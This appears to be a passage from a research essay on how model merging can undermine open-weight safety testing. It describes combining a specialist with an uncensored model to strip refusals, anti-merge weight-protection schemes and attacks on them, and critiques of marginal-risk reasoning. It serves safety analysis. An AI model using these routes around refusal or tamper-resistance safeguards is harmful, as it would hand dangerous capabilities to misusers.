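A developer could argue that testing merges is unnecessary if the fine-tuning test is harsh enough. Let $h(\theta)$ measure how much harm a model with weights $\theta$ can help with, and let $F(B)$ be all the models that a tester can reach by fine-tuning with a budget $B$. The test covers a merge $m$ if

$$h(m) \le \max_{\theta \in F(B)} h(\theta)$$

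This should hold in most cases because fine-tuning can change every weight, so with enough training it could in principle reach the same weights as any merge, or more harmful ones. The tester also trains directly for harm, whereas a merge only combines what its parents already contain. Ma and colleagues' 120 merges are consistent with this, since none complied with harmful requests much more often than its more compliant parent did.

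However, the inequality depends on the budget. A merge includes all the training that went into its parents, and the person merging them doesn't have to do any of it. Suppose a developer tests a model with 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and three other groups later publish specialists that each took 20,000 steps. A merge of the three contains the effects of 60,000 steps. Most of those steps probably had nothing to do with harm, but there are far more of them than the developer tested.

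What a release test can show is also limited by the tester's data. A developer might filter virology out of pretraining, try to restore it by fine-tuning on everything it can find, and release the model when that fails. Two years later, a research group could use its own unpublished results to train a virology specialist from that model. The specialist might still refuse harmful requests, but someone could merge it with an uncensored version of the same base model. No test at release could have included the specialist, because neither it nor its training data was available then.

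Today someone could remove a specialist model's refusals by fine-tuning or editing it, so merging would add little risk. It would add much more if the refusals withstood fine-tuning and editing but not merging, a combination nobody has tested.

Finally, the maximum a tester finds over $F(B)$ may be lower than the true maximum. If tamper-resistant training mainly makes the attack hard to optimise, the tester may miss nearby harmful weights that a merge could produce.

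A developer could cheaply close part of this gap by merging the new model with its own base and with public models from the same family, then running the same harm tests on the results. It could also train its own specialist model in a dangerous field and merge that, to anticipate specialists that others might publish later. This test could understate the risk if a later publisher had better data than the developer.

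### Models that stop working when merged

Other researchers have tried to prevent merging altogether by making a model that works normally alone but breaks when merged with another. They mostly want to stop people from taking a specialized model's skill without its owner's permission.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, do this by rewriting the weights without changing the model's output. Their method, MergeLock, uses a feature of a model's attention layers. These multiply two sets of weights together, called the query and key weights, so the model's output depends on their product. For any invertible matrix $A$,

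$$W_Q W_K^\top = (W_Q A)(A^{-1} W_K^\top)$$

The owner picks a random $A$ and publishes the rewritten weights. MergeLock treats another pair of attention weights in the same way.

Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers instead of matrices, 2 and 3, so their product is 6. The owner multiplies the query weight by 10 and divides the key weight by 10, giving 20 and 0.3, and the product is still 6. If someone averages this model with an unprotected sibling whose weights are 2 and 3, the merged weights are 11 and 1.65. Their product is 18.15, so the merged model calculates something quite different from either parent.

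Wang and colleagues report that merges with a protected model lost over 95% of their performance in most cases, on both image and language tasks. A method for realigning the weights recovered only about 5% of the original performance. The owner can keep the matrices as a secret key and share them with people allowed to merge. An older defence, PaRaMS, reorders interchangeable units in another part of the network and rescales parts of attention, but Wang and colleagues say attackers can often restore up to 95% of the merged performance. MergeLock's advantage may not last either, because *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports that an attack on defences of this general kind recovered up to 97% of an unprotected merge's performance.

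MergeGuard, by Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, changes what the model learns as well as how its weights are written. The owner first trains the specialist with a penalty on large weights, which spreads its skill over many small ones. The owner then subtracts a little of the specialist's own task vector $\tau$ from selected weights:

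$$\hat\theta = \theta - \beta\, M \odot \tau$$

Here $\beta$ is a small number and $M$ is a mask that selects the weights to change, excluding the layers that matter most to the skill. The protected model should tolerate the resulting loss of skill, but a merge weakens the skill further and adds interference from the other parent.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the protected model lost less than 1.5% of its performance, but protection reduced the accuracy of merged models from 86.8% to 12.2% on recognising traffic signs. For merges of the language model Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 1.5% on school maths and from 64.0% to 21.3% on coding. The merged model kept some coding ability, so how well the defence works depends on the task.

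TRAP² is the method that Jang and colleagues use to make a task vector fail when merging changes its strength. A plain average of eight models, for example, includes each one at an eighth of its strength. During training, they minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}_{s=1} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{s \ne 1}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the task vector. The first term is the model's error at full strength, which training reduces. The second is its error at randomly chosen other strengths. The minus sign means that training increases this error, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

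Tests of the method mainly used image classifiers, with eight tasks such as recognising cars, digits and satellite scenes. The table gives average accuracy for three systems when one protected specialist is merged with seven unprotected ones by task arithmetic.

| System | Before fine-tuning | Protected specialists alone | Merge, none protected | Merge, one protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.5% | 88.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
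| ViT-L/14 | 60.6% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 54.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% |

Protection made the merges perform worse than the models had before fine-tuning. But the unprotected merges were poor too, since combining eight specialists this way lost most of what they had gained from fine-tuning. Better merging methods give a fairer test. The best one raised the unprotected ViT-L/14 merge to 74.6%, but reached only 39.4% when one parent was protected.

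The evidence for language models is more limited. Jang and colleagues protected Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems. The protected model again worked normally on its own, but its performance collapsed when they merged it with another model. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on larger and more varied language models.

### Does blocking merges make anyone safer?

Jang and colleagues present TRAP² as a way to close the "governance gap" that merging opens in both safety training and licensing. An obvious objection is that this achieves little as long as someone who is blocked from merging the protected model can fine-tune it instead.

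The objection that fine-tuning is already easy is much weaker for licences than for safety. Someone who wants a specialist model's skill without permission would otherwise have to train their own model, which takes suitable data and may take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the person merging lacks the resources to retrain. In that case, merging makes the skill available without retraining, and a defence that blocks merging gives the owner real protection.

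Someone who wants a harmful specialist, by contrast, need only remove a public specialist's refusals, which is cheap enough that MergeGuard's assumption fails. Jang and colleagues tested whether training could repair a collapsed merge. Further fine-tuning brought the merge with a protected parent to 45.5% and the merge with an unprotected parent to 56.9%. A stronger method brought them to 49.2% and 73.8%. These results show that the damage is hard to undo, but someone who never merges the specialist has no damage to repair.

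All three methods also measure success by how badly a merge performs its tasks, which is a poor indicator of whether it still refuses harmful requests. The measure has some value for safety, because a merge that can't do anything useful can't do much harm either. But a merge that kept a fifth of its coding ability and lost all its refusals would count as a good result for the defence.

Publishers also have to choose to protect their models, and those who release uncensored models have no reason to. Protection would have to come from the publishers of specialist models, and one unprotected specialist model in the same field would be enough for someone determined to merge. Blocking merges would also hinder repairs such as SafeMERGE, which are themselves merges.

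These defences might help one group even now: well-meaning people who merge models. They will notice and discard a merge that produces nonsense, but they may put one that works well into a product without noticing that it has lost its refusals. But a refusal test would also protect them, while still letting them merge.

The objection that merging adds little safety risk holds today because harmful fine-tuning is already cheap. It would no longer hold if fine-tuning became expensive and merging were a cheap way around it, as in the bottom row of the price table. The safeguards on a tamper-resistant model would therefore need to include a defence against merging. Existing defences were built to protect specialist models and their owners, and the papers describing them don't show that they would protect refusals.

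### When every step looks small

The marginal risk of merging therefore depends on what people count as normal. Some critics think this is a flaw in the idea of marginal risk, because it allows the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases add up unnoticed.

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make this case against AI companies that compare their models with those of their rivals. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open weights, calling it "a slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one.

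The arithmetic is simple. If each release adds 5% to the risk from the one before, and the developer allows anything under 10%, every release passes. After 30 releases the risk is

$$1.05^{30} \approx 4.3$$

times what it was at the start. Taking smaller steps makes each one easier to approve without making the total any safer, as the LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* points out. Its author also notes that ten companies each adding 1% a month would add 10% between them, but concedes in a footnote that such sums overstate the total when the risks overlap.

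Anthropic and OpenAI give the main reply in the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined. Both companies argue that when a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, keeping their own stricter ones does little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would stay more protective than the rival and announce the change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more generally that when AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, it is usually better to measure the increase, provided that people define the baseline clearly and state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

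The companies' reply works only if an extra model adds little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt this for accidents, which increase with the number of users, and for models that people can use together to do more harm than either could do alone. Merging is a direct example of the second problem. A specialist model and an uncensored model might each look no worse than what is already available, and reviewing them separately before release would miss what someone could make by merging them.

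The one-command removal tool also gives the critics some support. It barely lowered the price of removal, yet far more uncensored models appeared after its release. Many of them probably duplicated one another, so the potential harm may have grown much less than the number of models.

To limit this problem, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The same approach would help with merging. A merge host deciding whether to screen requests this year can reasonably count cheap fine-tuning as part of the baseline, but a developer deciding whether a tamper-resistant model is ready for release can't, because the safeguard is supposed to prevent cheap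 fine-tuning.
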